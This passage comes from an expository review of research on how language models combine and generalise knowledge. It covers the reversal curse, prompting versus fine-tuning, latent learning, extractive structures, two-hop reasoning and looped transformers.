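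| Ending | Rules, each word counted once | Rules, every occurrence counted | Analogy, each word counted once | Analogy, every occurrence counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

The invented word "pepulative" shows how the versions differ. Of the nouns formed from known words ending in -lative, 88 end in -ity and 27 in -ness, which favours "pepulativity". But "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26 times, so counting every occurrence favours "pepulativeness", which GPT-J also preferred.

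This comparison alone is not strong evidence. For -ive, the best analogical model did not do significantly better than the best rule model, and the best match on the variable endings was only about 70 per cent. Hofmann and colleagues' other test is more convincing. They took real adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the training data, and measured how strongly GPT-J preferred that noun to the alternative. If GPT-J applied a rule, its preference should not depend on how often the noun occurs in the training data. But the preference was stronger for nouns that occur more than 100 times than for those that occur ten times or fewer. This held for all ten endings they tested, including the most regular.

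Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J does not form any of these nouns by rule. That may go too far, because a network could apply something like a rule while memories of particular words also affect its preferences. But the result shows that these memories matter even where the model's behaviour looks perfectly regular.

People seem to generalise by analogy too. When 22 native speakers judged the invented adjectives, the analogical model that counted each word once matched them best. It agreed with their majority choice for 76 per cent of the -ive words and 64 per cent of the -ous words, compared with 63.2 and 50.3 per cent for GPT-J, and 44 and 40 per cent for the newer GPT-4. The use of analogy therefore does not by itself distinguish models from people, but a word that occurs 1,544 times influences a language model's choice far more than a rare word does, while people seem to give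 both words equal weight.

### A new verb in the passive

In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) found a sharper contrast. They taught people and models an invented verb, "blorked", using only active sentences such as "The egg has always blorked the tomato". They then tested whether the learners would put the nouns in the right places in passive sentences. Anyone who knows how English passives work can do this without knowing what the verb means.

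The three experiments differed in how closely the new verb resembled existing ones. In the first, white things blorked red things, which fits no known English verb. In the second, buildings blorked vehicles, which is a little like "house" or "contain". In the third, people blorked drinks, which is very like "drink" or "sip". The choice of nouns should not matter if a model has a general representation of verbs that take an object, but a model that treats a new verb like a familiar one should do best in the third experiment.

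The 40 people in each of the first two experiments were about as accurate on passive sentences as on active ones, while every model was less accurate on the passives. The researchers ran the third experiment only on models, and some of them succeeded. BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, showed no reliable difference between the two kinds of sentence. A related model, GPT-BERT, was right every time when it filled in blanks, and Llama 3.2 1B did better on passives than on actives. GPT-2, Pythia and OLMo still did worse on passives. Wilson and Frank conclude that the models which succeeded had learned to treat "blorked" like "drink", and so could use it wherever "drink" can occur.

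The researchers chose the training settings with which the models best predicted passive sentences, which should have helped the models. But they excluded 16 of 56 people from the first experiment and 22 of 62 from the second, mostly for failing to learn the active pattern well enough, so the models were compared with people who had already shown they could learn the verb. The largest model had 2.8 billion parameters, so the experiment is weak evidence about the largest current systems. The researchers also taught the verb by fine-tuning, and a model might do better if it read the sentences in its prompt instead.

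The third experiment also gives some support to the first view. If the model handles "blorked" by drawing on the uses of "drink", then it can apply what it already knows to a word it has only just learned, much as the model seemed to apply its knowledge of Paris to "City 50337". The first two experiments suggest a limit to this, since without a familiar verb to draw on, the models could not fully transfer the new verb from active to passive sentences.

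### Skills as attached tools

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, described a similar contrast for whole skills in a 2025 online post. His example is a system that is far better than people at writing very fast programs for graphics processors. At one extreme, the system in effect has a weak, narrow AI attached to it as a tool. This narrow AI cannot draw deeply on what the rest of the system knows, and people could in principle extract it as a small model and use it themselves. At the other extreme, the system writes the programs using general abilities and strategies that it can also apply elsewhere. Extracting this skill would produce either a small model that was much worse at the task or a model that was quite capable in general.

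Greenblatt thought that the best models of the time were much closer to the first extreme for most of their skills, especially those they had practised most, such as competitive programming. He expected them to move towards the second as they improved. But he thought they would probably still integrate skills less well than people even when they matched people's overall performance, because they could compensate with speed, wide knowledge and enormous amounts of training data. This is the informed opinion of someone who works closely with such systems, and he did not measure how separable any skill was.

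Greenblatt expected more integration mainly because of his general impression of how well newer models did on tasks outside their training. He also cited a paper in which models could describe behaviour they had learned. One commenter objected that a model could correctly describe itself as a specialist in graphics programs and still be no use at anything else. In the commenter's view, listing its methods would help a model only if the methods also worked elsewhere and the model could act on the list. The commenter added that the paper had tested only GPT-4o and Llama 3, so it could not show a trend. Greenblatt accepted part of this, but he saw no sharp line between a model's awareness of its behaviour and awareness of its methods, and he thought the latter would lead it to use those methods more widely.

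In another exchange, a commenter discussed how well OpenAI's o3 model did at GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a photograph was taken. The commenter suggested this as the likeliest example of a skill that nobody had trained directly. But pictures with known locations are easy to collect, and a participant guessed that OpenAI had trained o3 on the game. Without seeing the training data, the participants could not tell whether o3 had been trained on the game or had transferred a skill learned elsewhere.

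Other commenters doubted the comparison with people. One noted that the human brain also has specialised parts, such as those that decode letters when we read. Another questioned how much people transfer what they learn from one skill to another. If someone who excels at one subject quickly learns a second, the first may have helped, or the person may be quick to learn anything.

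## The view that integration depends on where the information is held

The third view is that a language model uses information much more flexibly when it is in the prompt than when it is in the weights. A model may reason freely about a sentence in its prompt, yet fail to answer a simple question about that sentence if the sentence appeared only in its training data.

The way a model accesses information could plausibly explain such a difference. When a sentence is in the prompt, attention can bring information from any word in it to the position where the model produces its answer, so the question determines which part the model uses. A sentence the model was trained on remains only as small changes to the weights, which training made because they improved particular predictions. Those changes may not help with a question that calls for a different prediction.

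### Facts that work in one direction

The best-known evidence for this view is the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" cannot produce A when given B. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated it with facts about invented celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". The name always came before the description in 30 facts and after it in another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A third set gave other facts in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models could learn that such statements are reversible. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on this data, then questioned them in new wordings. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, answered these percentages of questions correctly:

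| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

A score of zero can hide partial learning, so the researchers also compared the probability the models gave the right name with the probability they gave a random name from the training data. They found no reliable difference in any of 12 training runs. More data and other training settings did not help, and models from a different family, Llama, failed in the same way. But the models could reverse a statement that was in the prompt.

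The researchers also asked GPT-4 about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given those parents and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33 per cent of the time, even with ten attempts per question. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not know what GPT-4's training data contained, and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid revealing information about individuals. But Llama models without such training showed the same asymmetry.

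The likely cause is that these models learn to predict each token only from the tokens before it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that the sentence "A is B" directly trains a model to predict B after A, but the reverse question requires it to predict A after B. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training may add information about B to the model's representation of A while adding nothing about A to its representation of B.

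*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) supports this with a method that estimates how much one training example affects a given output. A sentence that named an invented president before his office had some influence on a prediction that put the office first. But deleting the office from the sentence left the influence unchanged, so it came from the name alone and not from the relation between the name and the office.

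Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that very large training sets do not remove the problem, because most facts occur rarely in text and many may appear in only one order. They propose training on each text a second time with the words reversed but the names intact.

### What changes when a model learns to reverse

The reversal curse depends partly on the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80 per cent on a task where Llama scored zero. A model that passes the test might have stored the fact once, in a form it can use in both directions, or it might have stored the reverse as a second fact.

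In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) hid words in the training sentences and trained two models to restore them. BERT could use the words on both sides of a gap. Gemma 3 4B read from left to right, so the researchers showed it the sentence with a gap and then the complete sentence. They tested both models on reversals about fictional celebrities, in which a model trained on "A is B" must produce A when given B. BERT scored 86.4 per cent and Gemma 45.0 per cent, while ordinary training left Gemma near zero. Both scores fell to zero when the researchers never hid A during training, so the models needed practice at producing A with B in view.

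The researchers then recorded activations for each fact and its reverse, and found that the two were far apart. They also looked for a regular step from one to the other by calculating

Δ(reverse) = v(fact) − v(same fact reversed)

Δ(other) = v(fact) − v(a different fact)

where v is the activation vector. In the left-to-right model, a linear classifier could not tell the step to the reverse from a step to an unrelated fact. In BERT, it mostly confused the reverse with other facts about the same A. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably stored two separate entries, though they cannot rule out a more complicated, nonlinear link.

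A stronger test would change one entry and check whether the answer in the other direction also changed. Berglund and colleagues cite such an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who edited facts inside a model and found that the edits did not work in both directions. So a model can answer both questions correctly without having integrated the fact.

A more recent result shows that models can sometimes answer reversed questions without reversed training data. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the data, which contain no new information about anyone. A model with 1 billion parameters then answered about 50 per cent of reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none before.

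A simplified version of their explanation uses one couple, Alice and Bob. The training data includes the fact that Alice's husband is Bob. We can write the model's associations as a matrix, with a column for each name in the question and a row for each possible answer. The entry from Alice to Bob is 1, and the entry from Bob to Alice is an unknown x. Among the matrices that fit the data, training tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that is lower when the columns resemble one another.

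| Training data | Column for Alice (answers Alice, Bob) | Column for Bob (answers Alice, Bob) | Nuclear norm | Smallest when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fact alone | 0, 1 | x, 0 | 1 + \|x\| | x = 0 |
| The fact and the identity statements | 1, 1 | x, 1 | √(3 + x² + 2\|1 − x\|) | x = 1 |

Without the identity statements, any link from Bob to Alice makes the norm larger. With them, adding the link reduces the norm from about 2.24 to 2, so the model learns the link even though no sentence stated it. The full proof covers only a one-layer transformer and assumes that the model already represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites. Still, the experiment shows that the curse depends on what else is in the training data and is not a fixed limit of left-to-right models. This remedy still leaves about half the questions unanswered.

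### The same documents in the prompt and in training

To compare prompt and weights fairly, researchers should give a model the same information both ways. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with putting the documents in its prompt. For the largest sets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, because these sets repeated many facts and very long prompts made the model perform worse.

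With the fictional celebrities in its prompt, the model got nearly every reversal right. After fine-tuning it got almost none, because it always chose the names it had been trained to produce. The advantage of prompting over fine-tuning was smaller with nonsense statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The unfamiliar words may explain this, since the model also did worse when the celebrities in its prompt had nonsense names.

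On syllogisms such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon", models did better than chance after fine-tuning on the premises, but much better with the premises in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning sometimes succeeds by association. A model that often sees "troff" with "glon" and "glon" with "yomp" may link "troff" with "yomp" without following the logic, and for some syllogisms this gives the right answer.

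Fine-tuned models also did better than chance on reversals when the facts belonged to a larger structure. The researchers took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. To give an example with real words, a model might learn that birds include eagles and then have to say that eagles are a type of bird. If other articles mention that eagles have wings, the model has another clue to the answer. Putting the information in the prompt still worked better overall, but it hardly helped with the hardest questions, which were about categories for which the articles gave only the parent category.

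Putting the text in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning even on rephrased statements that required no inference, so part of the gap comes from how well the fine-tuned model learned the facts. The prompted model can also consult the text, while the fine-tuned model has to remember it. The advantage depends on the model, though. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, fine-tuning worked better than prompting on some tests, including syllogisms.

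### Latent learning in rats and models

A few months later, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), a group that included several of the same researchers, proposed a general account of these failures in *Latent learning*. The term comes from experiments on rats that Blodgett described in 1929 and Tolman developed further. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When the experimenters later put them back hungry or thirsty, they ran straight to the food or water, which showed that they had learned where it was when they didn't need it.

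Lampinen and colleagues argue that language models mostly lack this ability. Let x be an input, t a task that the model practises on it, and f(x, t) the correct output. Training then contains the sequence

[x, t, f(x, t)]

Let t′ be another task the model has learned from other examples but never practised on x, and let x′ be an input that lacks the information in x. The claim is that a model can learn everything in the sequence above and still fail to produce f(x, t′) when given only x′ and t′. In their example, x is "Plato taught Aristotle" and x′ is an empty prompt.

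| | Practised question, t: "Who did Plato teach?" | Unpractised question, t′: "Who taught Aristotle?" |
|---|---|---|
| Statement in the prompt | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Nothing in the prompt | Succeeds | Fails |

The three successes matter as much as the failure because they show that the model has learned the fact and can reverse a fact.

This claim is narrower than saying that learning in weights does not generalise. Lampinen and colleagues accept that training is good at combining many experiences to improve performance on related tasks. That may help explain why, in the hidden-city experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, training on the clues worked better than putting some of them in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues also discuss a model that replied in German after reading descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional German-speaking chatbot. They suggest that associations between the words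 may have been enough to produce this, and note that success rates in such studies are usually low.

They tested the claim on four benchmarks, with models that they trained from scratch:

- *Codebooks.* Each of 4,096 codebooks replaces 40 symbols with others. Training included the full definitions and many exercises in encoding, but for some codebooks certain symbols never appeared in the exercises. The test was to encode a sequence of these symbols without seeing the definition.
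- *Simple reversals.* Training contained 20,000 facts about 1,000 invented entities, and the reverse of all but 200 of them. The test was to produce those 200.
- *Semantic structure.* This was a larger version of the nonsense categories, with 1,100 entities and 64 possible answers per question. In one version, associations between words could give the answer away. The other version had fewer such cues.
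- *Gridworld.* An agent learned to reach 15 of the 20 objects in each maze, and the test was to reach the other five, which it had often passed. One version learned from images by trial and error, and the other by imitating ideal routes written as text.

On codebooks and simple reversals, the models recalled what they had learned and could apply it when it was in the prompt, but otherwise scored close to zero on uses they had not practised. On semantic structure, they did fairly well with strong associations and worse without them. In the mazes, they reached unpractised objects much less often than practised ones, and probably reached some of the unpractised ones by wandering around.

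### Supplying the right memory

If models use information better when it is in the prompt, an obvious remedy is to put old information back there. Many commercial systems already do this through retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues used an idealised version, oracle retrieval, in which they made sure the model received a relevant past example, mixed with irrelevant ones in most of the tasks. They supplied these examples during both training and testing, but did not train the model to predict the retrieved text.

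Performance on the unpractised uses became very good for codebooks and simple reversals. It improved less on semantic structure, and in the mazes it improved significantly but stayed far from perfect. In the controls, neither training on more text at each step nor retrieving only irrelevant examples produced these gains, which indicates that the model needed the content of the relevant example.

The model with retrieval also had to be trained to use retrieved text. In the simple reversals, one training document in eight stated a fact and its reverse together. Without these documents, the model answered only about 12 per cent of the test questions correctly. On codebooks, it scored about 6 per cent without the comparable documents. A retrieved example adds text to the prompt, but the model must have learned how to find the relevant part and transform it. A document that states a fact and then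 uses it trains this skill directly. The lack of such documents may also explain the small gains on semantic structure.

Retrieval produces integration as defined here if we consider the model and its store of examples together, because content from one setting becomes available for another use. This resembles the flexible retrieval account of human memory, in which people keep two episodes separate and connect them only when a question requires it. Lampinen and colleagues make a similar comparison with the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in remembering particular events. But the weights alone are no more integrated than before, and we should expect the old failures to return if we remove the store.

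The more serious objection is that the researchers connected the old facts to the new questions for the model, when recognising that connection is part of integration. In the text version of the mazes, they even had to choose past routes that started near the agent's current position. A real system has to search for itself, often by looking for passages that resemble the question. For the question about the author of *The Ninth Ferry*, such a search might find the passage naming Ilse Maro but miss the one about her birth in Norway, which mentions neither the novel nor the word "author". Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they set the search problem aside. Their results show what a model can do when it is given the right memory, but not how often it would find that memory itself.

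Even when the information is in the prompt, a model can form a representation of it and still fail to use that representation in a new task.

### Facts before implications

Models can draw some conclusions from facts in their weights. After fine-tuning on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", a model may correctly answer that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, in *How do language models generalize to implications of facts*, explain this with what they call extractive structures, made up of three kinds of component:

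- *Informative components* store the new fact as a change in their weights.
- *Upstream components* process the question so that it calls up the stored fact.
- *Downstream components* turn the fact into the answer, here from Tokyo to Japanese.

They identify these components by intervention. Let R be the log-probability of the right answer in the original model, and let C be a component with weights W before fine-tuning and W′ after it. The informative score of C is

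I(C) = R[W → W′] − R

or the improvement from updating C alone. The downstream score measures the improvement when C keeps its old weights but receives the input that the updated earlier layers would send it. The upstream score measures how much more the model depends on C once the later layers have their new weights. In practice, the researchers used linear approximations of all three.

They tested the account on OLMo 7B, an open model, with 20 invented people and 20 real cities. Some new facts linked a person to a city, and the test question asked for the language of the person's city. Others linked a city to a person, and the question identified the city by a landmark. The researchers also kept some layers fixed during fine-tuning. The scores below are the average rank of the right answer among the possible answers, where 0 is perfect and guessing would give about 9.5.

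| Layers that could not change | Person's city | Language of person's city | Person linked to city | Person linked to landmark's city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First two-thirds | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last third | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |

The model learned the facts perfectly in every case, but whether it could use them depended on where it stored them. To name the language of John Doe's city, it has to retrieve "Tokyo" early enough for later layers to work with it. If the fact is stored in the last layers, the model can still answer "Tokyo" but has no layers left to get from Tokyo to Japanese. Distinguishing only between facts in the prompt and facts in the weights is too simple, because the conclusions a model can draw from a fact also depend on where in the weights it is stored.

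Feng and colleagues propose that a model acquires the components that use facts when it is trained on an implication of a fact it has already learned. Suppose the model has learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo and is then trained on the statement that people in his city speak Japanese. Training can strengthen a path that retrieves Tokyo and leads to Japanese, and this path will also work for other people. If the implication comes first, the model has no fact to retrieve and can only memorise the answer.

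To test this, they invented two relations. "Dax" linked a person to a city and "wug" linked a person to an animal. Each city had its own animal, so if Tokyo's was the tiger, anyone who "dax" Tokyo also "wug" the tiger. They trained the model on the same documents about 80 people, with all the facts (the cities) first, all the implications (the animals) first, or both mixed together. They then taught it only the cities of 20 new people and asked for their animals. The model succeeded when the facts had come first or the two were mixed, and failed when the implications had come first. It had learned all the training statements in each case, so tests on the training documents would not have revealed this difference.

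In a second test, they tried to move the new ability into another model by adding and subtracting weights. They taught one copy of the model a set of facts F and then the implications of F. They taught another copy a different set, F′, with the same people in other cities, and combined the weights:

W(new) = W(F′) + [W(F, then implications) − W(F)]

If the difference in brackets contains a general way of getting from city to animal, the new model should give the animals that follow from F′. The average rank of those animals improved from 9.13 to 1.13. The rank of the animals that follow from F also improved, from 8.55 to 3.30, so the difference also contained some memorised answers. When the researchers instead transferred what a model had learned from the implications alone, the model mostly gave the old answers, and the rank of the animals that follow from F′ barely changed, at 8.38.

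This account may also help explain the reversal curse, although these experiments did not include reversals. The question about John Doe's city contains his name, which calls up the stored fact. A question about who directed "A Journey Through Time" contains only the description, so if the model stored the fact under Daphne Barrington's name, nothing in the question calls it up.

### Writing out the inferences in advance

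Putting the conclusions in the training data can also help a model use what it has learned. In the data-matched comparison, Lampinen and colleagues had a language model rephrase and reverse each sentence, and read the whole dataset and write down what followed from each document. They then fine-tuned Gemini on the original text and these additions. The fine-tuned model did about as well on the celebrity reversals as Gemini did with the documents in its prompt, and it did better on many of the other tests. Questions about categories with only one known fact remained difficult.

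This closes much of the gap in scores, but it may only move the inference from the test to the preparation of the data. If the added text states that the director of "A Journey Through Time" is Daphne Barrington, the model can answer by recalling that sentence. Somebody also has to decide in advance which conclusions to write out. Just comparing each of 2,200 documents with every other would take more than 2.4 million comparisons. And a model that has memorised a conclusion may keep it after one of the premises changes, as Joined did with the residents of Orlen.

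We can distinguish the two possibilities by testing facts whose conclusions nobody wrote out. Berglund and colleagues gave their models 30 facts in both orders, but this did not help the models reverse the others. Coda-Forno and colleagues also included many reversed facts in training, and ordinary next-token training still failed on the rest. But in the "dax" and "wug" experiment, written-out implications for 80 people did help the model with 20 new ones. So the added text can teach a general way of using facts, but it doesn't always.

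Varied wording can have a similar effect. In an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, from 2023, models memorised biographies with over 99 per cent accuracy and then practised answering questions about half of the people, but they could answer almost none about the other half. When the biographies had appeared in several wordings, the models did better on the other half. The rewording seems to have changed how the models stored the facts, so that they could use them in other tasks. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) gives a mathematical account of a simple case. In that case, fine-tuning need not revisit every fact, but it must cover enough of the ways the original text expressed them. Otherwise the model still stores the remaining facts but can't produce them when asked.

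Recall is therefore a poor guide to what a model can do with a fact. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which support new inferences, from inert ones, which a model can only recall. Lepori and colleagues use "inert" slightly differently, since an inert fact here still affects the answer to a direct question. The researchers taught models new associations, such as one between Paris and a crab, and tested whether the models extended them to related cases, such as Munich. How well a linear probe could read the relevant fact before fine-tuning predicted success better than whether the model could recall it. The probe result remained a useful predictor after the researchers controlled for recall, the size of the relation and how often the subject occurred. This is only a correlation, so we don't know whether making a fact easier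 to read would make it easier for the model to use.

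## Whether facts learned separately are combined

The three views lead to different predictions about two-hop questions that a model must answer without writing out its reasoning, such as "Where was the author of *The Ninth Ferry* born?" (the author is Ilse Maro, from Norway).

If models rely on shared representations, they should be able to use a middle term they have inferred as well as a name given in the prompt. Once a model has identified Maro, it should be able to use any fact it has learned about her, and its accuracy on two-hop questions should be close to its accuracy on the separate facts. If a model relies on many separate mechanisms, its success should depend on which combinations its training covered. If integration depends on where the information is held, the same model should combine facts well when they are in the prompt and badly when they are in its weights.

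### The same kind of question from the prompt and from memory

*ImplicitHop*, by Detkov and colleagues, tests the last of these predictions most directly. They gave two sets of questions to 15 open models with reasoning switched off. One set comes from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The researchers built chains of facts by stepping from one well-known entity to the next, for instance from *Jaws* to its director and then to his year of birth. They used 30 relations that each have a single answer, and kept 200 chains of each length from one to six facts.

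The models met these chains in three conditions:

- *In memory.* The prompt contained only the question. The researchers first asked about each fact separately and dropped any chain with a fact that the model did not know.
- *In the prompt.* The prompt stated the facts under invented names, so memory was no help. It also contained 16 decoy chains with the same relations. A model that just looked for a director and a year of birth would find 17 of each, so it had to start from the right film.
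- *In both.* The prompt stated the facts under their real names, among 16 real decoy chains.

The main comparison covers DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron. All three answered every question correctly when the two facts needed were in the prompt. When they had to recall both facts from memory, they answered only 37 to 64 per cent correctly, although they knew each fact. On questions that needed four facts, Kimi still answered 81 per cent correctly when the facts were in the prompt, but no model exceeded 12 per cent from memory.

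This is strong support for the third view, though the two conditions differ in more than where the facts are. The questions from memory use real names, so models may be able to answer them through shortcuts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues exclude questions whose first and last terms may have occurred together in training (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*). Detkov and colleagues remove chains with a direct link in Wikidata, but ordinary text can still mention the two ends together, so some of the 37 to 64 per cent may be remembered answers. The figures may also be too low, since some models do better on such questions when the prompt includes filler text.

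Even with the facts in the prompt, accuracy fell as the chains grew. Kimi correctly answered 99 per cent of questions with three facts, 81 per cent with four, 58 per cent with five and 29 per cent with six. Each extra fact reduced accuracy by a larger proportion than the one before, first by 18 per cent, then by 28 and then by 50. If every extra fact carried the same risk of error, the proportion would have stayed the same. The pattern looks more like a model running out of layers in which to do the next look-up than one making occasional slips, although the experiment did not test that explanation.

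The models did best when they had the facts both in the prompt and in memory. With six facts, they answered 36 to 71 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 4 to 29 per cent from the prompt alone and 2 to 6 per cent from memory alone. They may have combined what they read with what they remembered, or familiar names may be easier to follow than invented ones, as Lampinen and colleagues' results with nonsense names suggest. These scores don't show which explanation is right.

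### A graph in the prompt

The other half of *ImplicitHop* shows that putting the facts in the prompt is not always enough. The prompt describes a random network, or graph, of 50 to 60 nodes by listing the nodes, which have meaningless two-letter names, and then the links between them, such as AB-CD. The same three models named a direct neighbour of a given node 99 to 100 per cent of the time. When asked for a node exactly two hops away, they succeeded only 9 to 40 per cent of the time, and at three hops 12 to 24 per cent.

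They did no better on other kinds of question. They could usually say whether a given node was a direct neighbour, but their answers were close to chance for nodes three hops away. At two hops or more, they counted the nodes correctly in at most 16 per cent of cases and listed them all correctly in at most 12 per cent. The 12 other models, which range from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern.

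Some of the right answers are probably luck. Each node has three links on average, so in a graph of 55 nodes, about 8 lie exactly two hops from the start and about 14 lie exactly three hops away. A model that named a node at random would be right about 14 per cent of the time at two hops and 25 per cent at three, so the models did no better than chance at three hops.

Detkov and colleagues do not explain why a model that combines two facts from a prompt every time fails so often on the graph, but the two tasks differ in ways that could account for it. In a Wikidata chain, the question names each step. "The director of *Jaws*" identifies one fact with one answer, which determines the next look-up. In the graph, the links have no labels and the start node usually has several neighbours. The question does not specify which neighbour to use, so the model has to select one and then use it as a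 new starting point. If its activations hold a mixture of several neighbours instead, the next look-up has no clear target.

The question asks for a node whose shortest path from the start has exactly two links, so following two links is also not enough. Suppose AB links to CD and EF, and CD links to AB, EF and GH. Two steps from AB through CD can lead to GH, back to AB, or to EF, which is a direct neighbour of AB. Only GH is correct. The model therefore has to find a candidate and check that no shorter path leads to it, a check that Wikidata chains do not require.

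The third view therefore needs a qualification. A model can easily combine information in the prompt when the question specifies which piece to fetch at each step, but has much more difficulty when it must search for the right piece.

Models have to learn even the easy kind of combination. In the birth-year test from *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu put every fact in the prompt and named each step clearly, but Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, answered only about half of the questions correctly. Every other model scored within five points of guessing. All the models scored at least 99.1 per cent on a one-hop version of the task, so they could read a birth year off the prompt but mostly could not follow one link to reach it.

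These models had only the initial training on general text. Finished models are trained further, presumably with much practice at multi-step problems, and are often far larger. That may be why the models in *ImplicitHop* combined two facts without error. Allen-Zhu recommends that developers include simple reasoning examples early in training, because he expects the skill to be harder to add after a model has acquired most of its knowledge.

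### Why knowing both facts is not enough

In 2024, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o already failed to combine pairs of invented facts that Balesni and colleagues had taught them, though they did better when one fact was real. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* offers an explanation for such failures, based on a transformer small enough to study in detail.

The researchers trained this eight-layer model on 40,000 facts about 2,000 made-up entities, and on 273,600 two-hop examples drawn from only 95 per cent of those facts (the "practised" facts). The model learned the other 5 per cent just as it learned the rest, but never saw them in a combination. The test questions were all new, and the researchers sorted them by whether each of the two facts was practised. The last column of the table is for a looped transformer, a different design that they proposed as a remedy.

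| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | Improves later in training | 97% |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance | 97% |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance | 84% |

In the ordinary model, success depends on the second fact. The model has usually identified the middle term by the fifth layer. To see why the second fact matters, the researchers replaced the representation of the middle term at that layer with one of the same entity from a different fact. If Maro had also won last year's Harbour Prize, this would be like replacing the representation that the model forms for "the author of *The Ninth Ferry*" with the one it forms for "the winner of last year's Harbour Prize".

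Early in training, the replacement usually stopped the model from giving the right answer, so the model must have represented the same entity differently in different contexts. Later, the model still answered correctly after the replacement, and accuracy on new questions rose at about the same time. Representations from practised facts became interchangeable before those from unpractised facts, the same order in which the first two rows of the table improved. For the first step, the view of shared representations predicts this result, which also agrees with the experiments in which researchers swapped the unstated middle term in Claude models.

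The second step works differently. When the model is asked only where Maro was born, her name is in the input, so the lower layers can look up Norway and the upper layers only have to turn that result into an output. The researchers confirmed this split between layers by showing that a linear formula could predict the final activations from those at the fifth layer almost perfectly for single facts, but not for two-hop questions.

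In the two-hop question, the model identifies Maro only at the fifth layer. It then needs her birthplace, but the layers that can look it up have already run. The upper layers can look it up only if the model has learned that particular fact there from two-hop examples. An ordinary transformer therefore has to store a fact twice to use it in both the first and second hops, and Zhang and Chen give the same account of why such models fail. Feng and colleagues found the reverse problem in a model that had stored a person's city in its last layers, which left no layers to look up the city's language.

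The first two views each describe part of what this model does. It has a shared representation of the middle term, but it stores its knowledge about that term in two places, one used for direct questions and the other for the second step of a longer question. This may also explain why an invented fact is easier to combine with a real one than with another invented one. A well-known fact has probably appeared in many texts that use it as a second step, so a model may already have the extra copy in its upper layers.

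### Running the same layers twice

If the trouble is that the right layers come too early, a model could go through them again. An ordinary transformer with lower layers L and upper layers U computes

output = U(L(x))

where x is the input. A looped transformer uses one set of layers, F, more than once:

output = F(F(x))

The first pass can find Maro. The second pass uses the same weights, so every fact available in the first pass is available again.

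This works only if the layers can use their own output as input, because they learned facts about Maro from texts that contain her name. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* measured how closely the fifth-layer representation of a middle term resembled the first-layer representation of the same entity when it appeared by name. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no similarity, looping raised the score from about 0 in the ordinary model to 0.81 in the looped model.

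They repeated the test on real facts in ordinary language. Looped models correctly answered 74 to 79 per cent of the questions when the first fact had been practised and the second had not, and 62 to 66 per cent when neither had been. Looping is an imperfect remedy even at this scale, but it brings the results much closer to what the first view predicts.

Zhang and Chen show that looping does not always help. They created two separate groups of 500 entities and taught their models all the single facts about both groups, but gave two-hop examples for only one group. A plain looped transformer never correctly answered more than 1.2 per cent of the two-hop questions about the other group.

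Zhang and Chen's study differed from the earlier one in two ways that could explain this. They used two or four two-hop examples for each fact in the practised group, while the earlier study used about seven. Their test was also harder, because its middle terms had never played that role before. In the earlier study, only a random 5 per cent of the facts were unpractised, so nearly every entity had been a middle term in some other question.

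Zhang and Chen then built a family of looped models called Baton. At the end of the first pass, a Baton model converts its prediction of the middle term back into the vector for that word, which it gives to the second pass. The second pass receives Maro in the same form as if her name had been in the question. When the researchers trained the models to predict only the answers, two of the three versions answered almost all of the questions correctly.

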